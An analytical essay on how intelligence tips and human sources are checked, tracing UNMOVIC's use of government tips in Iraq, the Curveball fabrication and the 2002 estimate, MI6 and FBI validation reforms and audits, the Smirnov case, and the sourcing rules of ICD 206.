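Blix, who became UNMOVIC's chairman in March 2000, said he would love to have intelligence and suggestions of sites to visit, "but the traffic is one way". Governments could tell the inspectors where to look but would get no intelligence in return.

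He backed the rule with organisational changes. UNMOVIC hired its inspectors on UN contracts, trained them for several weeks and moved the transit base from Bahrain to Cyprus. It bought most of its own equipment, as well as commercial satellite images, which had become much sharper since the early 1990s. According to the Washington Institute, only the chairman and the officer in charge of intelligence received intelligence from governments.

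UNMOVIC also separated the division that planned and carried out inspections from the one that analysed the results, much as intelligence services separate handlers from analysts. It planned to rotate staff between the two, but in practice the divisions competed for the few experienced people.

The inspectors could rarely supplement the tips with human sources of their own. Between December 2002 and February 2003 UNMOVIC asked 28 Iraqis to attend private interviews, and at first all of them refused. Many wanted a government minder in the room so they could prove afterwards that they had revealed nothing. Blix recalled that perhaps fewer than ten interviews took place on UNMOVIC's terms. Washington and London pressed him to take scientists abroad with their families, but he expected little from this because the scientists would still have relatives in Iraq.

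### How many tips were right

Inspections resumed on 27 November 2002 and ended on 18 March 2003. In UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003), written in late February, Blix told the Security Council that about a dozen countries had provided relevant information and that inspectors had used much of it. He later told the Iraq Inquiry, from memory, that UNMOVIC received about 100 tips about sites, had time to visit about 30, and found no weapons of mass destruction at any of them. UNMOVIC inspected 411 sites in 731 inspections, so roughly 7% of the sites it visited came from governments' tips.

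According to the Iraq Inquiry's report, Britain used about 30 pieces of intelligence to suggest 19 sites for inspection. UNMOVIC visited seven, examined part of another, and surveyed one more with ground-penetrating radar.

In a BBC interview quoted in PR Watch's *U.S. Blocks U.N. Weapons Inspectors*, Blix said that only three tips had led to any find. One, from Britain, led to documents about using lasers to enrich uranium. Another, which he thought might also have been British, led to missile engines that Iraq had imported illegally. The discovery that most alarmed him in January 2003 was a set of empty chemical warheads, which UNMOVIC's inspectors found without a tip at a site that Iraq had declared.

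The success rate therefore depends on what counts as a hit. Three finds in about 30 visits is 10%. Blix had noticed that British witnesses spoke proudly of four hits out of ten, and replied that they should ask what the hit was. If a hit has to confirm the tip, the rate for weapons of mass destruction was zero. Undeclared engines would not confirm a tip about chemical weapons, just as the marijuana in Navarette's truck did not confirm the complaint about his driving.

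Thirty failures rule out a high success rate, but not a low one. If each tip had independently had a 50% chance of leading inspectors to such weapons, the chance of 30 failures in a row would have been about one in a billion. With a 10% chance per tip, it would have been about 4%, and with a 5% chance, about 21%. These calculations somewhat overstate the strength of the evidence, because several tips may have come from the same informant, and the sites UNMOVIC had time to visit may not have been typical of the 100.

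Iraq might also have emptied the sites before inspectors arrived, as it had sometimes done in the 1990s. But UNMOVIC reported that it had seen no convincing evidence that Iraq knew in advance where its teams were going. Iraqi minders learned when an inspection would start but not where it would take place.

According to the Iraq Inquiry, Blix told the Security Council in February 2003 that inspections that found nothing were still useful because they proved there were no weapons at those sites. On 20 February he told the British prime minister, Tony Blair, that his faith in the intelligence had weakened, though he still thought there were prohibited items in Iraq. He later told the Inquiry that defectors often want a reward and tend to say what their questioners hope to hear, and that London and Washington should have realised their sources were poor.

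The UNMOVIC chairman's own suspicion that Iraq had weapons is a reason not to overrate the inspectors' methods. Shortly before it closed in 2007, UNMOVIC maintained that inspections on the ground had proved better than national intelligence assessments, as Worsnip (2007) reported for Reuters. It had avoided claiming that Iraq possessed weapons. But gaps in Iraq's accounts had led its chairman to share the intelligence services' suspicion, and UNMOVIC had not ruled the weapons out when the war began.

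### Closeness and distance

Ekeus proposed that inspectors tell each government, in confidence, how useful its information had been, because a government cannot judge its source if it never learns what the inspectors found. The Carnegie report argued that intelligence services would otherwise stop sending information. Ekeus also wanted experienced inspectors to question defectors directly. Iraqi defectors were "notoriously imprecise about locations and dates", and someone who had been to the sites could get more precise answers than an intelligence officer who had not. Governments would still have to protect the defectors and their families, which the inspectors could not do.

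Blix was less strict in practice than his rule suggests. He thought UNMOVIC had probably told the governments that gave it tips whether it had found anything at the sites they named. Telling a government that its tip was wrong reveals little it could use for spying or bombing, so the argument for keeping a distance hardly applies to such feedback. But feedback helps only if the recipient will act on it. Blix reported the failed tips to the Security Council and warned both Blair and Condoleezza Rice, the American national security adviser, yet their governments remained confident enough to go to war.

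It is hard to tell whether UNMOVIC received less information because of its distance. About a dozen countries had helped it by February 2003 and more than 30 had helped UNSCOM, but UNSCOM had seven years of inspections in which to collect offers. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq* mentions allegations that governments held back some intelligence that the inspectors could have acted on. In March 2003 Blix told the Security Council that he would rather have twice as much high-quality information about sites than twice as many inspectors, according to a transcript published by Al-Bab.

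The benefits of distance are also hard to isolate. Iraq had frequently refused UNSCOM access to sites but never refused UNMOVIC. Blix thought UNSCOM's manner had humiliated the Iraqis and provoked some of the resistance, but by late 2002 an American army was assembling nearby, which gave Iraq a stronger reason to let inspectors in. The dispute over surveillance flights offers slightly better evidence. Iraq objected to American U-2s but accepted them in February 2003, after Blix proposed adding French, Russian and German aircraft. He believed the mix of countries made the flights less humiliating, though military pressure was growing at the same time.

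Both arrangements left the inspectors dependent on someone else's judgement of the original informant. UNMOVIC had to follow up tips about mobile laboratories, for example, which came largely from an Iraqi defector known as Curveball. An inspector who receives only a location cannot rule out circular reporting. Ekeus's confidential dialogue would at least have allowed UNMOVIC to ask each government about its source, but only the inspectors could have compared the answers, because each exchange had to be kept secret from other governments.

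## Curveball: a source nobody validated, 2000 to 2004

Curveball was the American codename of the defector behind most of UNMOVIC's tips about mobile laboratories, an Iraqi chemical engineer who flew to Munich in November 1999 and asked for asylum. *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) gives his real name as Rafid Ahmed Alwan. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*, he first told immigration officials that he had embezzled government money and faced prison at home. He then moved to a refugee centre, where he was one of many Iraqi applicants, and told German intelligence officers that he had helped to equip trucks for making biological weapons.

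The BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, questioned him from January 2000 to September 2001. He described seven mobile plants, three of them already running, and said a seed-cleaning programme served as cover. The BND would not let the Americans question him, saying he disliked them and spoke no English. It sent summaries to Defense HUMINT, the human intelligence branch of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which distributed 95 reports.

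By then his words had passed through several languages. He spoke Arabic, some English and later some German. The BND wrote its summaries in German, and DIA staff in Munich translated them into English and summarised them again. CIA artists then drew the trucks from his rough sketches.

In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate, the joint judgement of the American intelligence agencies, stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. Earlier estimates had said only that Iraq could have them. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* reported that, after the war, a commission appointed by President George W. Bush found that the new judgement rested almost entirely on Curveball.

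### Who was supposed to check him

Defense HUMINT did not try to find out whether Curveball was honest. One of its officials told the commission that it was only a "conduit" for his reports, and that analysts validated a source by judging his information credible. Defense HUMINT also maintained that nobody could validate a source they were not allowed to meet.

The commission disagreed, and divided validation into two jobs. Analysts can test whether a source's reports are consistent, technically plausible and in keeping with the access he claims, and they can look for corroboration. Operations officers have to confirm that he has that access, test his reliability and motives, and make sure no hostile service controls him. Analysts can't do this second job by reading reports, because a fabricator who knows his subject can give a consistent and plausible account.

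The commission accepted that validation was harder without direct access, but noted that the CIA's Directorate of Operations routinely tried to assess liaison sources it could not meet. Some of the evidence that eventually exposed Curveball, such as his personnel file in a Baghdad storeroom, was unavailable before the war. But Defense HUMINT could have pressed for the original transcripts, or asked why his story had changed after he applied for asylum. The CIA was still requesting transcripts on 24 January 2003, three years after the questioning began.

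### Warnings and how analysts explained them away

Curveball's story fitted what many people already suspected. UN inspectors had wondered about mobile weapons plants since 1992. In 1994, acting on an Israeli tip, they stopped ice-cream trucks in Baghdad but found only ice cream. Curveball dated the mobile programme to 1995, about when Iraq's fixed biological plants came to light, so analysts at WINPAC, the CIA's centre for weapons analysis, thought mobile plants were a logical next step for Iraq.

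The only American official to meet Curveball before the war was a doctor on loan to the CIA from the Defense Department. In May 2000 he took a blood sample to see whether Curveball had been exposed to a biological agent or vaccinated against one. The result was inconclusive, but the doctor noticed that Curveball had a terrible hangover and spoke excellent English. The hangover was weak evidence that he was unreliable, but his English showed that the BND had misinformed the Americans about him. The doctor also thought that the German case officer had "fallen in love with his asset", though he admitted this was only an impression.

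In early 2001 the Germans reported that Curveball was "out of control" and that they could not find him. WINPAC analysts knew about this and about the doctor's concerns, but did not change their view of his information.

A more serious problem concerned Djerf al-Nadaf, a group of warehouses south-east of Baghdad where Curveball said he had helped to assemble a mobile plant in 1997. In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that satellite images showed a wall across the route he said the trailers used. Analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive American satellites. They had some grounds, since information from 1998 indicated that the Iraqis had broken and rebuilt part of it. But the wall was already visible in May 1997. Curveball had not mentioned it, although he had made a model of the site for the Germans. Even if the wall was temporary, someone who worked there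 that summer should have known about it.

In April 2002 a second service that received Curveball's reports told the CIA it was inclined to believe a significant part of them because they were so detailed. It also said that it was not convinced he was wholly reliable, that his reports contained inconsistencies, and that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. The Los Angeles Times identifies this service as MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. The service continued to support his reporting officially, which made its doubts easier to set aside.

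Curveball's reporting improved while he was seeking residence in Germany, and he largely stopped cooperating in 2001, after the Germans granted him asylum. Wanting residence gave him an obvious motive to invent or embellish, although a genuine source might also lose interest in long interviews once he was safe, or run out of things to say. The interviewers could have checked which details he added only after they had shown an interest in them.

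Satellite images showed buildings at the places he named but no mobile plants. Analysts put this down to Iraqi concealment too. A CIA memorandum of September 2001 even argued that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden". Suppose, with invented figures, that the plants were as likely as not to exist, and that searches would have found them 40% of the time if they did. Finding nothing would then reduce the probability that they existed from 50% to about 38%. Perfect concealment would explain the empty sites, but the probability would only stay at 50%, so the empty sites still wouldn't be evidence that the plants existed.

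### Three supporting sources

When the agencies wrote the October 2002 estimate, they thought that three other people had corroborated Curveball.

| Source | Reports on mobile facilities | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Curveball | Almost 100 | The CIA and Defense HUMINT recalled them all in 2004 |
| An Iraqi asylum seeker | One, in June 2001 | He contradicted it in October 2003, but nobody recalled the report |
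| A former Iraqi major | One, in March 2002 | Defense HUMINT declared him a fabricator in May 2002 but did not recall the report |
| A fourth source | One | The CIA discovered that he was not the direct source of the information |

The Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein, had introduced the major to the DIA. The officer who questioned him suspected that somebody had coached him, but the resulting report described him as "considered reliable". The report concerned research laboratories and did not mention mobile production, so even if true, it would not have confirmed Curveball's main claim.

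In May 2002 Defense HUMINT issued a fabrication notice, which warns other agencies that a source has invented information. It did not attach the notice to the major's original report or withdraw the report. Analysts therefore had to remember the warning and recognise which report it applied to, although reports did not always make their source obvious. The major's claim was back in use by July, and the notes to the October estimate cited a magazine article that quoted him as an unnamed defector.

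In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell used the major's claim in a speech to the UN Security Council. A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the fabrication notice had attended two meetings to check the speech, but said he had not realised the claim came from the major.

The estimate attributed its judgement on mobile plants to multiple sources. This was literally true, but it hid how much the judgement depended on Curveball. His many reports made him look well informed, but they all came from a single witness.

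The intelligence services also reassured one another, in a kind of circular reporting where confidence, rather than a claim, returned to a service through another service. In 2001 representatives of four services met and judged the core of Curveball's reporting reliable, although no American or British officer was questioning him directly. German officials later told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans had repeatedly assured them there were three or four sources. John McLaughlin, the deputy director of the CIA, took the Germans' permission to use the information publicly as a sign that they must trust it.

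### The meeting of 19 December 2002

In the autumn of 2002 Tyler Drumheller, who headed the CIA's European operations, had lunch in Washington with a BND representative and asked for access to Curveball. Drumheller says the German called Curveball "crazy", said he might be a fabricator, and warned that the BND would deny this in public. Prados reports a different version from the memoir of George Tenet, then director of the CIA, in which the representative later denied having called Curveball a fabricator and said he had only warned that nobody could verify this single source.

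Drumheller said he had passed the warning on within the CIA but thought it was "no big deal", because he assumed there was plenty of other evidence. McLaughlin later argued that such a warning should have gone out at once as a formal notice, which might have kept the reports out of the estimate.

On 19 December McLaughlin's executive assistant held a meeting to settle how far the CIA trusted Curveball. Margaret Henoch, who led the group in Drumheller's division that dealt with Germany, argued that the agency should not rely on him because nobody had vetted him, the CIA could not meet him, and the Germans had doubts. She also noted that his reporting had improved and then declined. In an email before the meeting, she had conceded that he probably had some access to some of the information and might have been "embellishing, a bit".

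WINPAC's analyst on Iraqi biological weapons replied that Curveball's reports were detailed and technically accurate, and that another source had corroborated them. Henoch answered that the supporting evidence showed only that Curveball had been to the place he described, not that he knew of any weapons work there. Justice White had raised the same problem with tips from police informants.

Henoch also suspected that Curveball had taken some of his information from published material. At one meeting, according to the Los Angeles Times, the analyst said she had confirmed many of Curveball's details on the internet, and the group chief shouted back, "That's where he got it too".

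The analyst, who had studied the technical content of the reports closely, questioned whether Henoch knew them well enough to judge them. This was a fair point about the technical content, but Henoch's main objections concerned Curveball's motives and access, and knowing the reports better would not have answered them.

The executive assistant regarded the analyst as the "master" of the case. His summary the next day stated that American agencies and several foreign services had judged Curveball credible after an exhaustive review. The reasons included that contractors had reproduced Curveball's design and found that it worked, and that UNSCOM had discovered Iraqi documents about mobile fermentation. The design showed that a mobile plant was possible, and the documents showed that Iraq had considered something similar. Intelligence had also confirmed that some of the buildings Curveball described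 existed. Only one item on the list, a report from the other asylum seeker, described actual weapons production.

The summary mentioned that the BND refused access to Curveball and might be lowering its opinion of him, but it apparently went no further than the analyst. Henoch said that she and Drumheller then took their doubts to James Pavitt, the head of the CIA's Directorate of Operations, who told her that analysts should make the judgement. Pavitt did not remember the meeting but agreed that he would have left the decision to the analysts, which was much the same view that Defense HUMINT took.

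Drumheller said he had warned McLaughlin in person before Powell's speech. McLaughlin said he did not remember this and would never have let Powell use the information if he had known. The commission could not fully reconcile their accounts, but found that criticism of Curveball seemed to become milder when officers put it in writing and as it moved up the hierarchy.

### What "credible" meant

The estimate described Curveball as a defector whom the intelligence agencies "deemed credible". The commission found that the agencies apparently meant only that his reports were technically plausible. A reader who did not know this would have taken "credible" to mean that somebody had also assessed Curveball himself and found him trustworthy.

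The estimate did not disclose that American agencies had been refused direct access to him, or that the Germans found him difficult to handle. With that information, policymakers might still have believed him, but they would have known they were taking a risk.

Powell went further and presented Curveball as an eyewitness to production and to an accident that had killed 12 technicians in 1998. German officials told the Los Angeles Times that Curveball had only heard rumours of the accident and had never claimed to see anyone make biological agents. But these officials had an interest in blaming the Americans for the mistake, and the commission reported that Curveball did claim to have been present. Without the transcripts, Powell's staff could not tell whether the story was first-hand.

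### The inspectors at Djerf al-Nadaf

UN inspectors searched Djerf al-Nadaf on 8 February 2003, three days after Powell's speech. The warehouse doors were locked, so Rocco Casagrande, a microbiologist, climbed in through a metal flap. He took samples from the floor, the walls and a discarded shower basin. That afternoon he tested them for the DNA of dangerous bacteria and viruses and found none.

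These results were weak evidence because more than four years had passed since the supposed accident. The building's layout was more informative. Curveball had said that trucks could drive in at either end, but the inspectors found no doors there, and a solid wall about six feet high surrounded most of the building. The inspectors could show that his description was wrong without knowing whether he was honest.

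The Iraq Survey Group (2004), the American-led team that searched for Iraq's weapons after the invasion, visited the site six times. It found that continuous metal sheeting covered the ends of the building, with no sign that anyone had removed a door. The Iraqis had altered the inside of the warehouse, so the group could not rule out other changes, but it concluded that the site could not have worked as Curveball described.

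On 7 March, about two weeks before the invasion began, Hans Blix told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of mobile biological plants.

### Withdrawing the reports

In the spring of 2003 American forces found two trailers that the CIA took for mobile weapons plants. Curveball picked out parts in photographs of them that he said resembled parts of the plants he had described. This was a poor test, because he had a strong incentive to recognise something. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that the trailers almost certainly made hydrogen.

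The Iraq Survey Group questioned more than 60 people with possible links to the programme. Some were evasive, and none provided evidence that it had existed. Curveball did have access to the seed project, which helps explain why he knew real names and places. But he had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the secret work began, and travel records showed he was abroad at the time of the supposed accident. Investigators found no sign that the Iraqi National Congress or anyone else had directed him, and the CIA thought he had simply wanted asylum.

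The BND finally let a CIA officer question him in March 2004. The officer showed him satellite images of the wall, which he could not or would not explain. In May the CIA withdrew his reports, declaring that he appeared to have fabricated them.

By then CIA managers had forced two analysts out of WINPAC, one who had pressed them to admit the mistake and one who had wanted to reassess the claims about chemical weapons. Cirincione (2005), in *You Can’t Handle the Truth*, thought this showed that politics had influenced the agency's judgements. He criticised the commission for blaming poor methods without questioning the president or vice-president, and noted that the agencies' estimates had become much bolder only in 2002, although their managers and methods had not changed.

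On biological weapons, however, WINPAC had already claimed in October 2001 that Iraq was still producing at least three agents. The treatment of the two analysts is better evidence of political pressure, but it happened after the invasion, so it helps explain why the CIA took so long to withdraw Curveball's reports rather than why it had believed them.

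## Separate validation and stated sourcing: the reforms since 2004

Curveball's story got into the October 2002 estimate because nobody had validated him, and it persuaded readers because they did not know he was unvalidated. American and British reformers have since worked on both problems. They wanted staff other than a source's handlers to check him, and they wanted analysts to tell readers what they know about the source.

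### How MI6 stopped checking its sources

After the invasion of Iraq, MI6 reviewed the agents behind its reports on Iraqi chemical and biological weapons. A committee under Lord Butler, a former head of the British civil service, studied the results and reported in July 2004. Two agents had supplied about two-thirds of the reports that MI6 circulated during 2002. Both sometimes relied on sub-sources, people who gave information to the agent rather than to MI6.

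| Source | What emerged after the war |
|---|---|
| First main agent | Accurate on some subjects, but on chemical and biological weapons he could only repeat what his contacts in Baghdad told him |
| Second main agent | Established and reliable before the war, but MI6 now had serious doubts about a new sub-source he had quoted on weapons |
| A "new source on trial" | MI6 withdrew both of his reports in July 2003, and the supposed sub-source denied having provided the information |
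| Two other agents | Still reliable; their reports were less alarming than the rest |
| Curveball, by way of the BND | MI6 thought it too early to discount everything he had said; the committee called some of his reports seriously flawed |

MI6 had good reason to trust its two most productive agents on subjects they knew at first hand, but the agents had to rely on other people for information about weapons. A letter grade based on an agent's own record would have overrated a stranger he quoted.

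Butler's committee blamed long chains of sub-sources, questions outside agents' usual territory, and a shortage of sources that led officers to believe untried ones. It also found that MI6 had weakened its own checks, but it did not think MI6 had relied too heavily on exiles.

MI6 divides its work between Production officers, who run agents, and Requirements officers, who pass on what government departments want to know, then check and distribute the agents' reports. The service merged these functions in the mid-1990s to save staff, forming teams that each had a leader responsible for the team's whole output. One witness told the committee that checking then had to compete with the leader's need for results. MI6 had also moved experienced people into operations and left Requirements posts to more junior officers, who found it harder to challenge a case. A second witness thought the service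 had given too high a grade to some sources with dubious motives.

The chief of MI6, Sir Richard Dearlove, replied that the merger was meant to make the people who ran operations also answer for the accuracy of the intelligence. MI6 had also revised its procedures for evaluating sources between 1999 and 2001, but the new procedures took so much work that the service could not apply them to every case at once. He conceded that MI6 had been short of experienced officers just as it was trying to expand its coverage of Iraq.

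The committee accepted that the procedures worked when officers followed them, because MI6 had done well against other targets, such as the network through which the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold nuclear technology. Davies (2005), in *A Critical Look at Britain's Spy Machinery*, pointed out that the committee had published no comparable count of good and bad sources for those successes. Without that count, outsiders cannot tell whether MI6 had checked its sources better in those cases or had been luckier.

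Davies, a British political scientist who had researched MI6's administrative history in the 1990s, thought the decline had begun about twenty years earlier than the committee believed. After the Second World War, the head of Requirements sat on MI6's board alongside the head of Production. In the mid-1970s MI6 moved the armed forces' representatives out of the Requirements directorate, so its head lost some powerful backing. In 1979 MI6 merged the two directorates, and around the same time it began putting officers from both into shared offices.

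After the Cold War, MI6 cut its staff by a quarter and its senior staff by 40%. It abolished the post of deputy director for Requirements and put the checking sections under the regional heads of operations. Davies admitted that he, like the people involved, had overlooked how this would affect quality control. They were all thinking about how computers would speed up the distribution of reports.

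There was a case for bringing the two sides together. A former senior officer told Davies that Requirements officers who worked near the handlers got to know the agents better and became more alert to fabrication. But the same officer said that a handler's loyalty to his agent "tends to make sheep out of goats", and it was the Requirements officer's job to stop this.

The British government described its reforms in *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (March 2005). MI6 had appointed a full-time senior officer to oversee the quality of its reporting and the evaluation of its sources. It had also written new procedures and found more money for them. The intelligence agencies had agreed on standard terms for describing sources, and readers across government had received a confidential guide to the limitations of intelligence.

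Press reports in January 2005 indicated that MI6 was bringing back the deputy director for Requirements. Davies thought this would only restore the already weakened arrangement of 1993. He wanted the checkers to have their own seat on the board again, and to represent MI6 instead of the heads of operations when officials drafted national assessments. The second change would have addressed a real problem, since the managers who spoke for the reports in 2002 were also responsible for producing them.

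### How a validation unit works

In the United States, the director of the CIA is the national manager for human intelligence, and a directive that took effect in January 2008 set common validation standards for all the agencies that collect it. The fullest public account of these checks in practice is the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Management* (2019), which covers an agency that investigates both crime and espionage.

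In December 2006, the Justice Department tightened its rules for FBI informants, whom the bureau calls confidential human sources, partly because of James "Whitey" Bulger. Bulger committed murder and other crimes while he was an FBI informant, and his handler tipped him off so that he could flee. The rules now include special reviews for anyone who has been a source for more than five years, since handlers may become too friendly with people they have known that long.

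By 2019 the FBI had three main kinds of review.

| Review | What triggers it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Annual | Every source, once a year | A senior manager in the field office that runs the source |
| Long-term | More than five consecutive years as a source | A committee of FBI officials and federal prosecutors, with a report from headquarters |
| Significant source | The field office selects a source connected with an important case | A panel in the field office, after which headquarters agrees or objects |

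A validation unit at FBI headquarters writes the reports for the significant-source panels, and for most of the period it also handled the long-term reviews. Its analysts do not meet the source. For a long-term review they study one year of his file in depth, read the annual reports from the last five years, search certain databases and list what he has contributed. They do not try to corroborate what he said, so a plausible fabricator could pass the review if his file showed no signs of trouble.

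A reviewer can recommend that the FBI keep the source, keep him on certain conditions, or close his file. The conditions might include a polygraph or an operational test, in which officers observe how the source behaves in a situation they have arranged. For long-term sources, the committee makes the final decision. But the committee does not review sources who report for national security investigations or foreign intelligence, so the strongest of these checks does not cover the cases most like Curveball's.

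### What the auditors found at the FBI

The number of people working on validation at FBI headquarters fell from 213 in February 2010 to 29 in March 2019. The FBI had cut some of the analysts because it expected budget reductions in 2013, and when the reductions turned out differently it sent the posts to the field offices instead. Nearly half of its long-term sources were waiting for a review in May 2019, although the auditors could not verify the figure because the FBI's records did not reliably show which sources were due for one.

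From July 2017 to August 2018, a single supervisor did all the long-term reviews. She told the auditors that one person could not clear the backlog and that she had received only on-the-job training. She then trained her successor, who said that he checked annual reports for completeness and did not read the files in depth.

In April 2019 the FBI decided to return the work to the validation unit, which had 18 analysts. Each analyst was to complete two long-term reviews a quarter, for a unit total of 144 a year. At that rate the unit could keep at most 720 sources on a five-year schedule, even with no backlog.

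FBI officials justified neglecting these reviews by arguing that long service was not a useful sign of risk and that they wanted to spend their limited time on the most dangerous cases. From 2013 they ranked sources with a points system in which long service counted for three points on a scale from two to five. In December 2015 they stopped counting it. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General accepted that the FBI might be right, but objected that it had dropped a mandatory check without asking the department to change the rule. The auditors also cited a handler who had entertained at least one long-term source at home several times.

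The committee's reviews appear to have been worth doing. Between February 2016 and November 2018 it made 414 decisions about long-term sources, and in about a third of them it closed the file or added a condition, question or recommendation. One of the sources it rejected was a child sex offender. Some of its interventions were minor, such as a reminder to obtain a manager's approval, so they don't show that a third of the sources were bad.

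The committee was supposed to have ten voting members, five of them prosecutors, but one FBI official and one Justice Department official generally made all the decisions. When one of them could not attend in July 2018, the FBI cancelled the meeting, and the committee did not meet again until October.

Headquarters rarely, if ever, objected when field offices decided to keep a source. Between March 2017 and September 2018, field offices held 718 panels on significant sources and closed 39 of the files. They decided to keep the other 679 sources, and the validation unit agreed every time. If the unit had had even a 1% chance of objecting to each decision, the chance of 679 agreements in a row would have been about one in a thousand.

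The agreement may mean that the field offices decided well, or that they sent only easy cases. They chose which sources to submit, and nobody at headquarters checked the selection. One official told the auditors that the offices might be sending "softballs", and another was sure that they were avoiding troublesome sources. The auditors did not test this suspicion. A former chief of the unit gave a simpler explanation for the agreement. He said he saw the unit's role as supporting the field offices rather than overseeing them.

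Some disagreement may also have gone unrecorded. Several analysts said they had instructions to record only facts in their reports, not conclusions or recommendations. One could suggest a polygraph to the handler by telephone but not in the report.

FBI officials attributed this partly to the courts. Prosecutors may have to give the defence any information that undermines their witness, and some prosecutors' offices would not use a source with negative comments in his file. The FBI therefore had a good reason to leave such comments out, but doing so made the files less useful for validation, because an agent who takes over the source later needs to see them.

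The auditors found the same deference in how the FBI applied its rule about handlers. An agent who wanted to keep a source for more than five years needed approval from the head of the field office. In a sample of 37 such cases from 2018, eight files gave no reason for leaving the source with the same agent. In the other 29, the reasons were generally the source's trust in the agent, their rapport and the source's productivity. Trust and rapport help an agent get information, but the rule was meant to guard against them. The FBI could not show the auditors any case in which a manager had refused approval.

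### Alexander Smirnov

Alexander Smirnov, a Ukrainian-born Israeli businessman and longtime FBI source, told the bureau in 2020 he had heard that Joe Biden and his son Hunter had each taken a $5 million bribe from Ukraine. In 2023 he added that the Russians had secretly recorded Hunter Biden. *Why Is Trump's DOJ Still Helping the Russian-Linked Liar Who Smeared Biden?* (Corn, 2026) reports that the FBI did not take up either story, but that Republicans in Congress used the bribery claim in 2023 and 2024 to argue for impeaching Joe Biden.

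Prosecutors charged Smirnov in early 2024 with lying to the FBI. He pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to six years in prison for the lie and for not paying tax on more than $2 million of income. International Business Times UK's *Disgraced FBI Informant Alexander Smirnov Admits Fabricating $10M Biden Bribery Hoax* (2026) reported in June that he had since tried to take back his confession, with the support of President Trump's Justice Department. At the start of September his appeal was still open, with a hearing due on the 17th.

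In his appeal, Smirnov argues that the judge broke a term of his plea agreement about reducing his sentence for time already spent in custody, which the judge denies. If Smirnov wins, he could withdraw his plea and face a new trial, but the ruling would add no evidence for his story that the Bidens took bribes.

The case does not prove that the FBI's validation had failed, though it followed the audit by only a few months. Corn, a sharp critic of Trump, points out that nobody has publicly investigated how the bureau handled Smirnov, or whether Russian intelligence, with which Smirnov acknowledged having ties, was behind his stories. The FBI's decision not to pursue the stories could mean that somebody there had doubts. But validation helps only if its results stay attached to the report wherever it goes. Any doubts at the FBI did not stop politicians from using the bribery claim for nine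 months.

### Telling readers about the source

The US director of national intelligence sets rules for all the intelligence agencies through numbered Intelligence Community Directives (ICDs). ICD 203 contains the general standards for analysis, and ICD 206 contains the rules for describing sources. The Federation of American Scientists' list *Intelligence Community Directives* dates the revised versions of both to January 2015. The new ICD 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, replaced a version from October 2007.

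ICD 206 gives analysts three main ways to tell readers about their sources. A source reference citation is an endnote that identifies the report behind a statement, including its originator, date and classification, so that a reader with the right clearance can find it. A source descriptor briefly describes what affects a source's quality, such as access, motives, possible bias, validation and the age of the information. A source summary statement should explain the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a group, which of them matter most to the main judgements, and where they support or contradict one another.

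The October 2002 estimate described Curveball as an Iraqi defector "deemed credible". An analyst following ICD 206 might instead have written something like the entries below, using only what American services knew or could have worked out at the time.

| Part | Possible wording in October 2002 |
|---|---|
| Citation | Defense HUMINT, followed by the report's number, title, date, page and classification; information from Germany's BND |
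| Descriptor | An Iraqi chemical engineer who says he helped to assemble a mobile plant in 1997. The BND questioned him from January 2000 to September 2001 and would not let American officers do so. No American service has validated him. His reporting improved while he was seeking asylum. Another service is not convinced that he is wholly reliable, and satellite images conflict with his description of one site. |
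| Summary statement | The judgement that Iraq has mobile plants rests almost entirely on this man. Two other sources have each reported once on mobile facilities. We give no weight to a third, whom Defense HUMINT declared a fabricator in May 2002. Satellite images show buildings where the main source said they were, but no plants. |

This wording replaces the ambiguous word "credible" with the facts a reader would need to decide whether to believe him. It does not call him a liar, and the reader could still have believed him.

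The citation rule also makes circular reporting easier to spot, because analysts should cite the most original source they can use. Someone who had traced the magazine article cited in the 2002 estimate's notes back to its unnamed defector might have found the fabrication notice about him.

A weakness of ICD 206 is that the analyst has to take the descriptor of a secret source from the original reports. If he changes it substantially, he must say so and explain why. An analyst who copied the words "considered reliable" from the fabricator's uncorrected report would have complied with the directive. Accurate descriptors therefore depend on a validation staff that discovers the problem and corrects every report the source has affected.

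Other provisions leave gaps that a hurried or reluctant author could use. The U.S. Intelligence Community strongly encourages summary statements but does not require them. In an emergency, analysts can send out a product without sourcing and reissue it with sourcing within 30 days, but someone may act on it before then. The rules also apply to analysis rather than to raw reports from informants, so they would not have required a warning on Smirnov's allegation.

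For published material, analysts may write their own descriptors. If a source could change or disappear, such as a web page or the transcript of an online chat, they must keep a record of it for at least a year. The 2015 directive predates today's AI chatbots, but their answers would seem to belong in this category, because the same question may produce a different answer the next day. The directive also provides for further standards when new kinds of sources appear. In December 2024 the agencies issued one, ICS 206-01, on citing public information, commercially available information and open-source intelligence.

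### Warnings that readers passed over

Britain had some experience labelling sources before the Iraq war, with mixed results. Documents from a trial in the early 1990s showed that MI6 officers were supposed to separate a source's first-hand knowledge from hearsay and from the source's own opinions. According to Davies, the reports on Iraq appear to have followed this practice. When the second main agent began to quote a new sub-source, MI6 warned readers that the sub-source had links to opposition groups and might be embellishing.

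Despite the warnings, the Joint Intelligence Committee, in which senior officials agree on assessments for ministers, became more confident. On 9 September 2002 it stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was prepared to use them. Four new reports from three sources had influenced it. In the first, most of the informants had only assumed that Iraq had chemical weapons. The next two came from one man, who relied on "common knowledge" in his circle, and the later report largely repeated the earlier. The fourth was about mobile biological plants and came from a new sub-source who never reported again.

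Each of the four reports may have carried an accurate label, but nobody seems to have assessed them together, which is the purpose of a summary statement. None contained first-hand confirmation that Iraq had chemical weapons, and two of them were closer to one report than two.

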